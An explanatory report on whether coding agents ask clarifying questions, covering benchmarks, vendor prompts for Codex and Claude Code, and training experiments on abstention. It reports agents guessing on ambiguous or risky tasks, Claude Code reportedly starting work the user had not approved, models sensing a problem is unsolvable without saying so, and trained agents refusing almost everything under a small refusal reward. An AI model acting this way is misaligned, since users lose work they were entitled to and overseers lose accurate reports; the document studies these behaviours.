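Pu and colleagues deleted one or two pieces of a task, then ran agents on the shortened version several times to see whether the deletion mattered. They call a variant outcome-critical if every run failed, divergent if some run succeeded but the runs ended differently, and benign if the agent reliably succeeded. They discarded variants that had become a different, complete task. For example, removing the ages from "find all users aged 18 to 34" leaves a clear request for all users. Checking whether each deletion matters improves on HumanEvalComm, which expected a question about every altered problem.

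The final set has 285 variants. The agent can question a simulated user that knows the original task and which details are missing. Pu and colleagues also added a note to the agent's prompt that begins "This task may be missing critical information," tells the agent to ask for any missing details, and warns that an automatic grader will look for exact answers. They point out that this doesn't force the agent to ask. It is still a strong hint that real users seldom give, because a user who knows that a detail is missing will usually just add it.

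Even with the hint, the models differed enormously. This is the share of runs in which each one asked at least one question:

| Model | MCP-Atlas | TheAgentCompany | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% |

On MCP-Atlas, every model did better when a user answered its questions. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 47% of the shortened tasks without a user and 78% with one, though it had solved all of them with the full text. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 rose from 69% to 91% with a user and Gemini 3 Pro from 69% to 73%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 79% and Gemini 3 Flash fell from 73% to 72%.

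The last column is the most relevant to the suspicion about training data. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in about three quarters of the runs on tool use and office work but in only 11% of those on code, as one would expect if its training on code had never included anyone to ask. But there are other explanations. Only 31 of the 100 SWE-Bench Pro variants are outcome-critical, compared with about half in the other two sets. A code project also contains more clues than a folder of spreadsheets, and Pu and colleagues used a different agent program for each benchmark. Still, if Claude Sonnet 4.5 had asked about every outcome-critical variant and no others, its rate on code would have been 31%, about three times the actual rate.

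GPT-5.2 has the opposite problem. It asked in 81% of runs, so even if it asked in every run on the 65 outcome-critical and divergent variants, it must also have asked in at least 46% of the runs on the 35 benign ones, where the missing detail made no difference.

The 22-point gain probably overstates how much the user's answers helped. Without a user, GPT-5.2 solved 0% of the outcome-critical SWE-Bench Pro variants and 100% of the others. The definitions would produce this split if the labels came from GPT-5.2's own runs. Tasks it failed through bad luck would then be labeled outcome-critical, and a later success would look like the result of asking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of the variants labeled outcome-critical without a user.

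The scoring is biased in the other direction. Pu and colleagues count a variant as solved if at least one of three runs succeeds, which favours guessing. In the earlier example of two equally likely readings, a guess succeeds 40% of the time and an informed attempt 80%. Over three tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.6³ = 78% for guessing and 1 − 0.2³ = 99% for asking, so the measured benefit of asking is 21 points, compared with 40 for a user who gets one attempt.

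Simulated users can also be more helpful than real ones. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a real user who complained that a display wasn't updating properly. A simulated user replaying the session identified the faulty function calls and told the agent how to fix them. That simulator included code in its messages 3.46 times as often as real users did.

Pu and colleagues then varied the prompt to see whether agents would take the user's time into account. In 300 runs on MCP-Atlas, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when the prompt described a user waiting in the session to answer. It asked 124 when the prompt described a busy executive who should be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure. The average share of each task it completed rose by 26 points with the first user and 17 with the second. Changing how the prompt describes the user can therefore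 more than double how often an agent asks, without any change to its training.

### When in a task an answer still helps

On a long task, an answer can come too late. Suppose an agent spends 30 steps building a table by calendar quarter before it learns that the user meant fiscal quarters. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, a study from the consultancy PwC, call the share of steps that depend on the missing detail the agent's commitment, *C*(*t*). They reason that the value of an answer at time *t* is at most

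value at the start × (1 − *C*(*t*)),

since the agent can't undo the steps it has already taken. (In code it often can, at some cost, so the bound is looser there.)

To measure this, they took 84 of the LHAW variants and turned off the agent's ability to ask. Instead, they inserted a message containing the missing detail after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the steps that the task normally takes. On MCP-Atlas, the chance that at least one of three runs succeeded was:

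| When the agent got the detail | Missing goal | Missing input |
|---|---|---|
| In the original request | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| After 10% | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

An agent that learns its goal within the first tenth of the task does as well as one that knew it from the start. An agent that learns it 30% of the way through gets only a quarter of the benefit. Gulati and colleagues conclude that answers about inputs stay useful until about halfway through, but the benefit at 30% and 50% is only 0.03, which is small for a study of this size.

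Their results on code contradict their claim that any answer after the midpoint is worse than none. When a SWE-Bench Pro task lacked a constraint, agents succeeded 56% of the time if they never received it and 68% of the time if they received it 90% of the way through. This makes sense because a programmer who learns at the last minute that names must be in lower case can usually still change them. Only 18 of the 84 variants are code tasks, so these figures are rough.

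Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany in which the models decided whether to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 did ask, its first question came 43% of the way through on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came at the halfway point. At either point, an answer about the goal hardly helps.

Timing may also explain part of the two-agent system's advantage in *Ask or Assume?*. According to Vaughan, Claude Sonnet 4.5 working as a single agent asked 44% of its questions in the late stages of a task, while the two-agent system asked 85% of its questions in the early and middle stages.

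### Missing goals and ambiguous goals

LHAW deletes information, so it mostly tests whether an agent notices that something is missing. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-BENCH*, compared missing information with ambiguous information in the same tasks. They adapted 48 command-line tasks, such as setting directory permissions or reporting on access logs, and wrote seven versions of each. One version is complete, and in each of the other six, the goal, context or constraint is either ambiguous or missing. For example, a request to count the lines in a file becomes a request for "a suitable summary" when the goal is ambiguous, and only names the file when the goal is missing.

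They ran five models in four harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and manage its work. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run succeeds if the agent finishes the intended task without breaking any of its rules.

| Version | Finished the task | Succeeded | Estimated success if someone had answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 76.5% | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
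| Missing goal | 13.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Ambiguous constraint | 72.3% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Missing constraint | 77.5% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The last column is an estimate, since nobody answered the agents' questions. For each run in which the agent asked something, Huang and colleagues replaced the result with the average success of the same model in the same harness on the complete version of the task. If the agent solves the complete version two times out of three, for example, the run counts as 0.67. This assumes that the answer would have supplied all the missing information, and that the agent would then have worked as if it had known it from the start. Both assumptions are generous, since many of the questions in ClarEval missed the point, and the agents that Peng and colleagues tested struggled to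 use the answers they got.

The success rate with a missing goal is half that with an ambiguous one, but some of those failures are sensible behaviour, because an agent that stops to ask what the user wants gets no reply and fails. The estimated gain is 24.1 points for a missing goal, and each run can gain at most one success, so agents must have asked in at least 24% of those runs. The gain for an ambiguous goal is only 6.6 points, which suggests that they asked much less often. GPT-3.5 showed the same pattern in HumanEvalComm. An ambiguous goal still gives an agent something to build, so the problem is easier to overlook than a missing goal.

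LHAW offers some support for this. Pu and colleagues either deleted details or replaced them with vague phrases such as "the file". Gemini 3 Flash's success rate on TheAgentCompany was 30% after deletion and 19% with vague phrases. The researchers suggest that vague phrases lead agents to make confident wrong assumptions, while deletions leave gaps that agents may notice.

The zero for missing constraints is less meaningful. The agents finished 77.5% of these tasks, but the grader checked for rules that the request no longer mentioned, such as a ban on opening certain files. An agent with no sign that a rule exists has no reason to ask about it. Grading on such rules resembles using an overspecified test, and it lowers every model's average.

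How often the models asked also depended on the harness. In NullClaw, the five models asked in 26.6% of the underspecified runs on average. In Codex, OpenClaw and NanoBot, the same models asked in 8.5% to 10.7% of them. The asking rate varied about twice as much across harnesses as across models (standard deviations of 7.4 and 3.9 points). The harness also changed which model did best. Switching from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised the average success of DeepSeek V4 Pro by 8.6 points and lowered that of GPT-5.6 Sol by 8.1.

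Of the five models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna had the two highest success rates on the complete tasks but the two lowest on the underspecified ones.

### Asking with and without a prompt

These studies used different tasks and models, so one can't simply line up their asking rates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 appear in several of them, however:

| Study | What encouraged the agent to ask | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
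|---|---|---|---|
| *Ask or Assume?*, code | A second agent looked for gaps | 69% | – |
| Pu and colleagues, code | A note that information may be missing | 11% | 81% |
| Pu and colleagues, office work | The same note | 79% | 87% |
| Gulati and colleagues, office work | A way to ask, with the decision left to the model | 23% | 52% |

Both studies took their office tasks from TheAgentCompany. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked more than three times as often in LHAW as in Gulati and colleagues' sessions, and Gemini 3 Flash asked in 32% of LHAW runs but never in theirs. The note in LHAW's prompt is the obvious explanation, but Gulati and colleagues used only seven base tasks, and their choice of tasks may account for some of the difference.

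On code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked about 11% of the time after reading the note and 69% of the time with the intent agent. The intent agent faced vaguer issues, whereas Pu and colleagues removed only one or two details from each task. Even so, the model evidently hasn't lost the ability to ask, whatever its training data looked like, though its training may have set a low default. Another benchmark also suggests a low default. *ClarifyCodeBench and the Clarification Gap* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.29 rounds of questions per task and GPT-5 averaged 0.70.

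AM-Bench tests the newest models of these studies, including a version of DeepSeek V4 Pro from August 2026. Averaged over the four harnesses, its models asked in about 14% of the underspecified runs. This is the closest estimate in these studies of a default rate of asking for 2026 models, though each harness presents tasks differently, and a third of those runs had unclear constraints, which agents rarely ask about. Like the agents that Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested, they usually worked with the information they had instead of asking.

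A wrong guess matters less when a user is watching and can correct it. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) replays recorded coding sessions with a simulated user. In one session, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, wrote a patch that showed a help message in a case where it shouldn't have. The simulated user asked for the correction in the next turn, so the mistake did little harm. A wrong guess about which server to restart is harder to undo. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode on vague instructions for running live systems, and varied how much damage a wrong action could do. The size of the possible damage had only a weak effect on what the agents did, whereas an agent that weighed the consequences of a mistake would become much more careful as the possible damage grew.

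## Claude Code and Codex: what deployed agents are told about asking

In AM-Bench, the same five models asked questions at least two and a half times as often in one harness as in the other three. Companies that sell coding agents write their own harnesses, including the instructions a model reads before the user's request. If those instructions discourage questions, an agent may guess for reasons unrelated to its training data.

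### What OpenAI tells Codex

OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* for GPT-5.3-Codex includes a starter prompt for developers who build their own agents on that model. Under this prompt, the agent should make reasonable assumptions when details are missing and deliver a working version. An instruction to "not end your turn with clarifications unless truly blocked" appears twice in almost the same words. OpenAI was still publishing this prompt in September 2026.

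The prompt does allow some questions. The agent should stop and ask if it notices unexpected changes in the project, and it can end with questions if it keeps rereading the same files without progress. Neither exception covers a request with two reasonable readings. Such a request rarely leaves an agent "truly blocked", because it can always implement one of the readings.

OpenAI started from the default prompt of an earlier Codex model and optimised it against internal evaluations of correctness, completeness and "bias for action", among other qualities. It advises developers to allow even more autonomy when they run evaluations, "though in actual usage more clarification may be desirable". If OpenAI's internal evaluations had nobody to answer questions, as in SWE-bench, optimising against them would favour prompts that discourage asking. The lack of anyone to answer could then lead a deployed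 agent to guess because of its prompt, without affecting its training.

Codex has a tool called `request_user_input` for asking the user questions. On 3 February 2026, OpenAI made the tool unavailable in Default mode, where Codex does most of its work, and told the agent to rely on assumptions there. The change appears in *Agent IDE* (2026), a modified public copy of Codex's code. The tool still worked in Plan mode, where the agent plans before coding. OpenAI later allowed the tool in Default mode too, but told the agent to prefer assumptions and ask only when a question is unavoidable.

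In June 2026, OpenAI advised users to switch to Plan mode for ambiguous tasks, or to have Codex interview them about a rough idea. This works if the user knows the request is ambiguous. Someone who asks for a list of "top customers" with revenue in mind may never think of ranking them by number of orders, and so may have no reason to switch modes.

OpenAI's *Collaboration Style* (2026), an instruction file in Codex's public code as of April 2026, discourages questions even more strongly. It describes a mode called Execute, which Codex doesn't offer in its menu, so the file is better evidence of OpenAI's thinking than of what users get. When information is missing, the agent should "not ask the user questions" but make a sensible assumption, continue, and briefly mention the assumption in its final message.

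This rule applies even though the user is assumed to be present ("the user is right here with you"). To keep the user from waiting, the agent should also spend no more than 60 seconds on research in a turn. An engineer with a vague issue can search the project or ask someone, and these instructions limit both.

### A newer model that waits for confirmation

In December 2026, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* described the opposite tendency. When the user's intent is unclear, GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation. OpenAI suggests prompts that tell the model to make "reasonable, reversible assumptions", state them, and stop to clarify only if it can't continue, the scope changes significantly, the user has to make a decision, or the next action is irreversible or destructive.

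This is some evidence against the theory that training makes agents guess, because the trained model hesitates and is instructed to continue. However, OpenAI doesn't say how often the model hesitates, and waiting for approval isn't the same as asking for a missing detail. An agent that proposes ranking customers by number of orders and waits for approval does still give the user a chance to object.

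The guide also describes a tool that lets the agent ask a question and meanwhile continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. Asking then delays the work less, although it still interrupts the user. The tool should work well for a small detail such as a file name, but it should help less when the goal itself is unclear, because almost all of the work then depends on the answer.

OpenAI's general policy lies between these prompts. The *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives the example of an assistant that deletes every file when a user asks it to clean up the desktop. To avoid such mistakes, the assistant should consider which actions depend on its assumptions about the user's intent and "ask clarifying questions as appropriate". *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) added that agents are expected to "fill in details autonomously"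 while carefully controlling side effects in the real world. OpenAI acknowledges in the same post that training can inadvertently teach behaviour that conflicts with the Model Spec. An agent that guesses too much might therefore have learned to do so in training, whatever its prompt.

### What Anthropic tells Claude Code

Anthropic tried several ways of getting Claude Code to ask structured questions. In one attempt, described in Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent*, Claude wrote its questions in a set text format but sometimes added sentences or dropped options. Anthropic then built AskUserQuestion, a tool that shows the user a dialog and makes the agent wait for an answer. Claude can use it at any time, but Anthropic particularly prompted it to do so in plan mode, where Claude explores the code and proposes changes before editing anything. In September 2026, Anthropic still described clarifying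 questions as "especially common" in that mode.

Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input* distinguishes clarifying questions, such as which database to use for a new project, from requests for permission, such as permission to delete files. A permission request can also expose a misunderstanding. A user who expects a change to the invoices will probably step in when Claude asks to edit the orders.

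Claude Code used to start in a mode that asks before most edits and commands. By late November 2026, Anthropic had made "auto mode" the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. In this mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. According to the documentation, the mode also "nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions", but Claude will still ask if the user's prompt depends on it.

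The reviewing model blocks actions that go beyond the request, target unfamiliar infrastructure or seem driven by hostile content. These rules would not block an agent that ranks customers by number of orders when the user meant revenue. Users who want fewer questions but still want permission requests can choose the Proactive style, in which Claude makes reasonable assumptions about routine decisions "rather than stopping to ask", according to Anthropic.

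In *Proceed Without Asking*, a 2026 blog post, elliotmilco complains that Claude Code kept starting work he hadn't approved. When he investigated, the agent showed him a passage, apparently from its system prompt, according to which the user isn't watching and "cannot answer questions mid-task". Anthropic hasn't confirmed this wording in its documentation, and a model can misreport its own instructions. If the passage is genuine, Claude Code is told that nobody can answer even when a user is at the keyboard, and not asking would be the right decision if that were true.

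### How often Claude Code stops to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It also asked more often than users interrupted it.

Anthropic took a separate sample of 500,000 completed turns, where a turn is the work Claude does between starting and stopping. Claude sorted the reasons it had stopped, and these were the most common:

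| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

These are shares of Claude's stops, so they don't mean that Claude asked about 13% of vague requests. Calculating a missed-question rate would also require the number of vague requests that Claude acted on without asking. Claude may have missed some questions, since users stepped in to provide missing technical context or a correction in 32% of the sampled human interruptions. Asking might have prevented some of those interruptions, but others presumably corrected plain programming mistakes.

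Anthropic says its result suggests that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but adds that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Longer tasks also give an agent more chances to ask, so questions would probably increase somewhat with complexity even if the agent could not tell when one was useful. Claude did the classification, and privacy rules prevented people from reading the sessions, so nobody checked which questions were necessary.

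### The case for guessing, and its limits

In an unattended run, asking a question can take longer than guessing. Suppose a user starts a ten-minute task and leaves for an hour. If the agent asks a question straight away, it waits for the user and finishes after 70 minutes. If it guesses correctly, the work is ready when the user returns. If it guesses wrong, redoing the task takes another ten minutes, so the correct version is still ready after 70 minutes. Guessing is never slower here, provided that the user spots a mistake immediately and the agent can undo its work.

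Answering a question takes attention even when the user is present. If each question takes two minutes of the user's time and the agent misreads one request in ten, guessing saves time on average as long as the user needs less than 20 minutes to notice and correct a misreading.

Anthropic's data suggest that misreadings are often easy to recover from. The median Claude Code turn lasts about 45 seconds, so most wrong attempts waste little time. Experienced users also seem to prefer watching Claude to approving each step. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rise, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. In a separate sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that other companies and developers built on Claude, only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

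But the longest turns are getting longer, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. In the sample of tool calls, 67% of those on highly complex tasks had some human involvement, compared with 87% on the simplest ones, even though misreading a complex task can waste more work.

Stating assumptions at the end is a partial remedy. If the agent makes five independent assumptions that are each 90% likely to be right, the chance that all five are right is only 59% (0.9⁵). If any are wrong, the user has to find them in a summary that may also describe hundreds of changed lines. In the Execute file, OpenAI tells the agent to treat a suggestion as accepted if the user doesn't react to it, so the agent will treat a wrong assumption as accepted if the user overlooks it.

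Both companies' policies rely on the agent to judge when a wrong assumption would be serious. OpenAI asks its agent to make reversible assumptions, and Anthropic's Proactive style limits assumptions to routine decisions. But the agents in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* were hardly more careful when a mistake could do more damage. If an agent can't tell which assumptions are risky, telling it to guess only about the safe ones won't help much.

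### Why usage data can't identify the cause

Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions about ambiguous tasks, but its default mode now discourages such questions. A usage figure reflects this training and the default mode, as well as which tasks users bring and which mode they choose. Anthropic calls autonomy "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product".

The higher rate of questions on complex tasks shows the difficulty. Suppose Claude asks in 40% of plan-mode sessions and 10% of others, regardless of how hard the task is. If people use plan mode for 10% of simple tasks and 60% of complex ones, the totals come out like this:

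| | Simple tasks | Complex tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Questions in plan mode | 4% of sessions | 24% of sessions |
| Questions in other modes | 9% of sessions | 4% of sessions |
| Total | 13% | 28% |

With these invented numbers, Claude would ask more than twice as often on complex tasks without recognising that they were complex. Anthropic acknowledges that plan mode may have influenced its actual result.

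A company may also discourage questions in the prompt because its model asks more of them than users like. Someone who saw only the finished product could then wrongly conclude that the model had never learned to ask.

Switching the default to auto mode lets Anthropic measure the mode's effect on asking. It could compare how often the same model asked before and after the change, ideally by assigning the starting mode at random, because people who switch back to the old mode probably differ from those who don't. Measuring the effect of training would require giving the same instructions and tasks to models trained on different data. Outsiders can't do this with Claude Code or Codex, because they can change the prompt but not the training data.

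## Mathematics: what happens when every training problem has an answer

Outsiders can't change the data Claude Code or Codex was trained on, but they can train small open models on different data and compare them. Researchers have done this in mathematics, where it is fairly easy to make a problem unanswerable. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) trained copies of the same models either on problems that all have answers or on mixes in which some don't.

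### Training with and without unanswerable problems

Song and colleagues used four small models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, three of them versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and one a version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The training data came from DeepScaleR, which has about 40,000 problems, mostly from mathematics competitions. In the baseline run, the model received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, much as a coding agent receives 1 only if the hidden tests pass. In the other runs, they replaced 1%, 10%, 30% or 50% of the problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" received 1. Every prompt, including those in the baseline run, instructed the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer.

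OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the unanswerable versions. It could delete a necessary fact, make one vague, add an impossible condition, ask about something not in the problem, or remove the question. In one original problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, starting from 1, and erases one of them. The average of the rest is 35 7/17, and the erased number is 7. Without the words "starting from 1", other answers fit too. A model trained only on answerable problems assumed there were 18 numbers and concluded the erased one was 37. A model also trained on unanswerable problems worked out that the text didn't determine the first number or how many numbers there were, and replied "I don't know".

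The arithmetic behind 37 is correct, and only the 18 numbers are invented. A coding agent makes the same kind of mistake when it picks one interpretation of a vague issue and implements it well.

Two of the researchers checked a sample of the altered problems by hand and judged 87% of o3-mini's versions to be sound. Some of the remaining 13% probably still had an answer, and on those the training rewarded the model for refusing needlessly.

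### What a tenth of the problems changed

The refusal rate is the share of unanswerable problems to which the model replied "I don't know". On UMWP, a set of school-level word problems that people had labelled as unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 30% to 8% after training on answerable problems alone. The other models' rates also fell, though they were low to begin with.

The table compares training on answerable problems alone (the first number in each cell) with training on a mix that was 10% unanswerable (the second):

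| Model | Refused, unanswerable word problems | Refused, unanswerable factual questions | Solved, school problems (GSM8K) | Solved, competition problems (AMC 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |

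The two runs differ only in their training problems and in which responses are rewarded, so the data must have caused the difference. Making 1% of the problems unanswerable had almost no effect, and the smallest model needed 30% before it refused reliably.

Accuracy on ordinary problems fell a little. The biggest drops were on the AMC set, which has only 40 problems, so they are partly noise. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B lost 10 points there although it hardly refused even the unanswerable problems, so needless refusals can't explain its loss. The drop was clearer with a 50% mix. Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45%, and Llama's from 36% to 25%.

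Whether the 10% mix is worthwhile depends on *u*, the share of a model's requests that are unanswerable. If a correct refusal counts the same as a correct answer, the mix gains Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 0.77*u* on school-level problems and loses it 0.05(1 − *u*), so it improves the overall score once *u* exceeds about 6%.

The factual questions, such as "where are all aliens located?", had no counterpart in the training data. Song and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. That may be true, but the test contained only unanswerable questions, so a model that replied "I don't know" to every factual question would have scored 100%. Ruling this out would require measuring how often the models say "I don't know" to factual questions that do have answers, the equivalent of a needless-question rate.

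### Later tests

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, ran a similar comparison with puzzles and competition problems that contain contradictions, such as a maze with every route blocked. They measured how often a model recognised that a problem was unsolvable. The trained models in this table had 120 steps of training:

| Training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
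|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6% | 38.8% | 41.7% |
| Solvable problems only | 4.1% | 62.6% | 68.8% |
| Solvable only, with a penalty for wrongly calling a problem unsolvable | – | – | 4.2% |
| Solvable and unsolvable, with the same penalty | 46.3% | 81.5% | – |

Llama behaved as in the earlier study, but the two Qwen3 models got better at recognising unsolvable problems without having trained on any. This may be because showing that a maze has no way out takes the same skill as finding the way out, so better searching improves both. Word problems with missing facts are different, because searching the problem can't supply those facts.

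The third row is worrying for coding. During that training, the model could only lose points by calling a problem unsolvable, and it almost stopped doing so. Training an agent only on clear issues while penalizing it for each question would discourage questions in the same way.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, removed one number from each of 582 school math problems. They counted a response as abstaining if it identified the gap and then either declined to answer or asked for the missing information. GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the problems. Among models trained to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 abstained on 17% and OpenAI's o1 on 56%, so reasoning training doesn't always reduce abstention. Yet DeepSeek-R1's reasoning expressed doubt that the problem was solvable in 95.5% of cases, usually by the second step. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err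 Knowingly* (2025) also finds that reasoning models recognize that a problem is unsolvable without saying so.

Fan and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 50 responses that DeepSeek-R1 had given to formulas with undefined variables, such as "What is the value of ln(a + b)?" Afterwards, the model abstained less often on the school problems. DeepSeek-R1 abstained on only 6% of formulas with undefined variables, so the model mostly saw unanswerable questions being answered. Coding agents trained to imitate lucky guesses at unclear issues could also learn to guess.

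Comparisons of released models mostly give similar results. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), a benchmark of 20 question sets, models fine-tuned for reasoning were more accurate than the models they came from but worse at abstaining. A prompt describing when not to answer helped both kinds. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026), Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families. The gap between answering well and abstaining well was larger in the reasoning versions, which they attribute to the reasoning training. This is weaker evidence than training copies of one model on different data, because two releases of a model can differ in many ways.

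Tsvilodub and colleagues then trained four small models on data that was about 60% unanswerable. All the rewards they tried made the models abstain more often when they should. Two of the rewards, including one that scored only the final response, lowered accuracy on answerable questions by just 2 or 3 points.

### Why mixing in a few problems can fail

In mathematics, the model has only the text in front of it. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, tried the same remedy on an agent that searches Wikipedia, which is closer to a coding agent. They mixed unanswerable questions into its reinforcement learning and tested it on questions that have known answers. Some of the agents had first learned to search by imitating 5,000 sessions from a stronger model:

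| Unanswerable share of training | No imitation first: refused | No imitation first: correct | Imitation first: refused | Imitation first: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% | 47.2% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| 10% | 6.0% | 48.3% | 0.1% | 54.5% |
| 20% | 29.3% | 42.5% | 0.4% | 55.1% |
| 30% | 52.2% | 30.5% | 1.8% | 55.7% |

Without imitation, a 30% share made the agent refuse half of the test questions and reduced its correct answers by a third. After imitation, the same share had almost no effect. The imitation stage probably explains this, because an agent that had only imitated the stronger model refused none of the test questions. Reinforcement learning strengthens what a model already does at least occasionally. If an agent refuses once in 500 attempts, only about 2% of groups of ten attempts contain a refusal to reward. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) describes the same obstacle in models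 that never refused. Its remedy is to rewrite failed attempts to end in a refusal and add them to the training data.

Zhang and colleagues also tried paying a fixed reward for every refusal, whatever the question. Without imitation first, a reward of just 0.05 made the agent refuse 99.9% of the time. The arithmetic of comparing attempts within a group helps explain why. Suppose that nine of ten attempts are wrong and earn 0, while one refuses and earns *r*. The group average is 0.1*r* and the standard deviation is 0.3*r*, so the advantage of refusing is

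(*r* − 0.1*r*) / 0.3*r* = 3,

whatever the value of *r*. On questions that the agent never gets right, a tiny reward therefore encourages refusal as strongly as a full one. A small bonus for asking questions could backfire in the same way, because a coding agent could collect it on every hard issue, clear or not.

Training worked better when the reward for refusing a question depended on how often an earlier version of the agent had answered it correctly. The best version that began with imitation refused 19% of the questions. It was right on 66% of the questions it did answer, up from 56%, while the share of all questions it answered correctly fell only from 55% to 53%.

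### Declining and asking

In the mathematics experiments, as in most coding datasets, only an answer earns a reward when every task has a checkable one. When a model in the experiment by Song and colleagues declined a problem, the task ended and the grader could score the response at once, because the problems with no answer were already identified. A coding agent's question, however, has no value until somebody replies, and the agent still has to write the fix.

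Asking is harder to set up than declining because the training needs a simulated user. But if the user's reply helps, the agent passes the hidden tests more often, so the ordinary test-based reward encourages asking. Nobody has to label which issues are unclear or decide how much to reward a refusal. Training still needs a penalty per question to discourage needless ones.

*Soohak* (2026), a benchmark of research-level mathematics, keeps some of the problems that its curators rejected for missing assumptions or logical flaws. A model gets credit on these only if it points out that the problem has no well-defined answer as written, and a bare refusal gets none. Curators of coding datasets could likewise keep the issues that their clarity filters reject and reward an agent for naming the missing detail. This would not require a simulated user, but grading would be difficult because OpenAI's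 annotators disagreed about most of the issues that at least one of them had flagged.

As with the single-function exercises, an agent trained on self-contained problems might also give up before searching the project for the missing detail. Zhang and colleagues make the related point that a search agent's ability to answer a question changes with what it finds.

In one respect, coding data may encourage guessing more than the mathematics data did. A lucky guess at a vague issue that the clarity filter missed can pass the hidden tests, whereas a guess at an unanswerable problem in Song and colleagues' experiment always scored 0.

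However, recent commercial agents behave differently from the small models in these studies. After training only on answerable problems, the small models almost never said "I don't know", even though every prompt invited them to. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of its runs on code when Pu and colleagues told it that information might be missing. Either its training rewarded asking questions, or training only on answerable problems has a weaker effect on larger models.

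## PPP and CLARITI: training with a user who can answer

In the mathematics experiments, the model had no one to answer its questions, so the best it could do with a flawed problem was decline it. Two projects have trained coding models with a simulated user. PPP, from November 2025, trains an agent that can ask questions while it works. CLARITI, from April 2026, trains a separate model that asks its questions before the coding agent starts.

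### How PPP sets up its tasks

PPP stands for productivity, proactivity and personalisation, the three things it rewards. It introduces an environment called UserVille, in which a language model (GPT-5-Nano during training) plays the user and the agent has a tool for asking that user questions. To make precise requests vague, a language model rewrote each one to keep at most one key detail, which cut the average SWE-bench issue from 194 words to 11.

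They trained Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, an open model from ByteDance, on software tasks from SWE-Gym. Having the agent repair code in every training attempt would have taken a lot of compute, so it only had to list the functions that a fix should change. The task score, F1, combines the share of listed functions that are correct with the share of correct functions that are listed. For example, if a fix changes two functions and the agent lists one of them plus a wrong one, it scores 0.5.

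Each training task appeared 13 times, 12 times as a vague request and once with its full text. The 12 vague copies came with different user preferences. One user accepts only multiple-choice questions, another answers only at the start, a third wants at least three questions, and a fourth wants none.

The reward adds up three parts:

- Task success is the F1 score.
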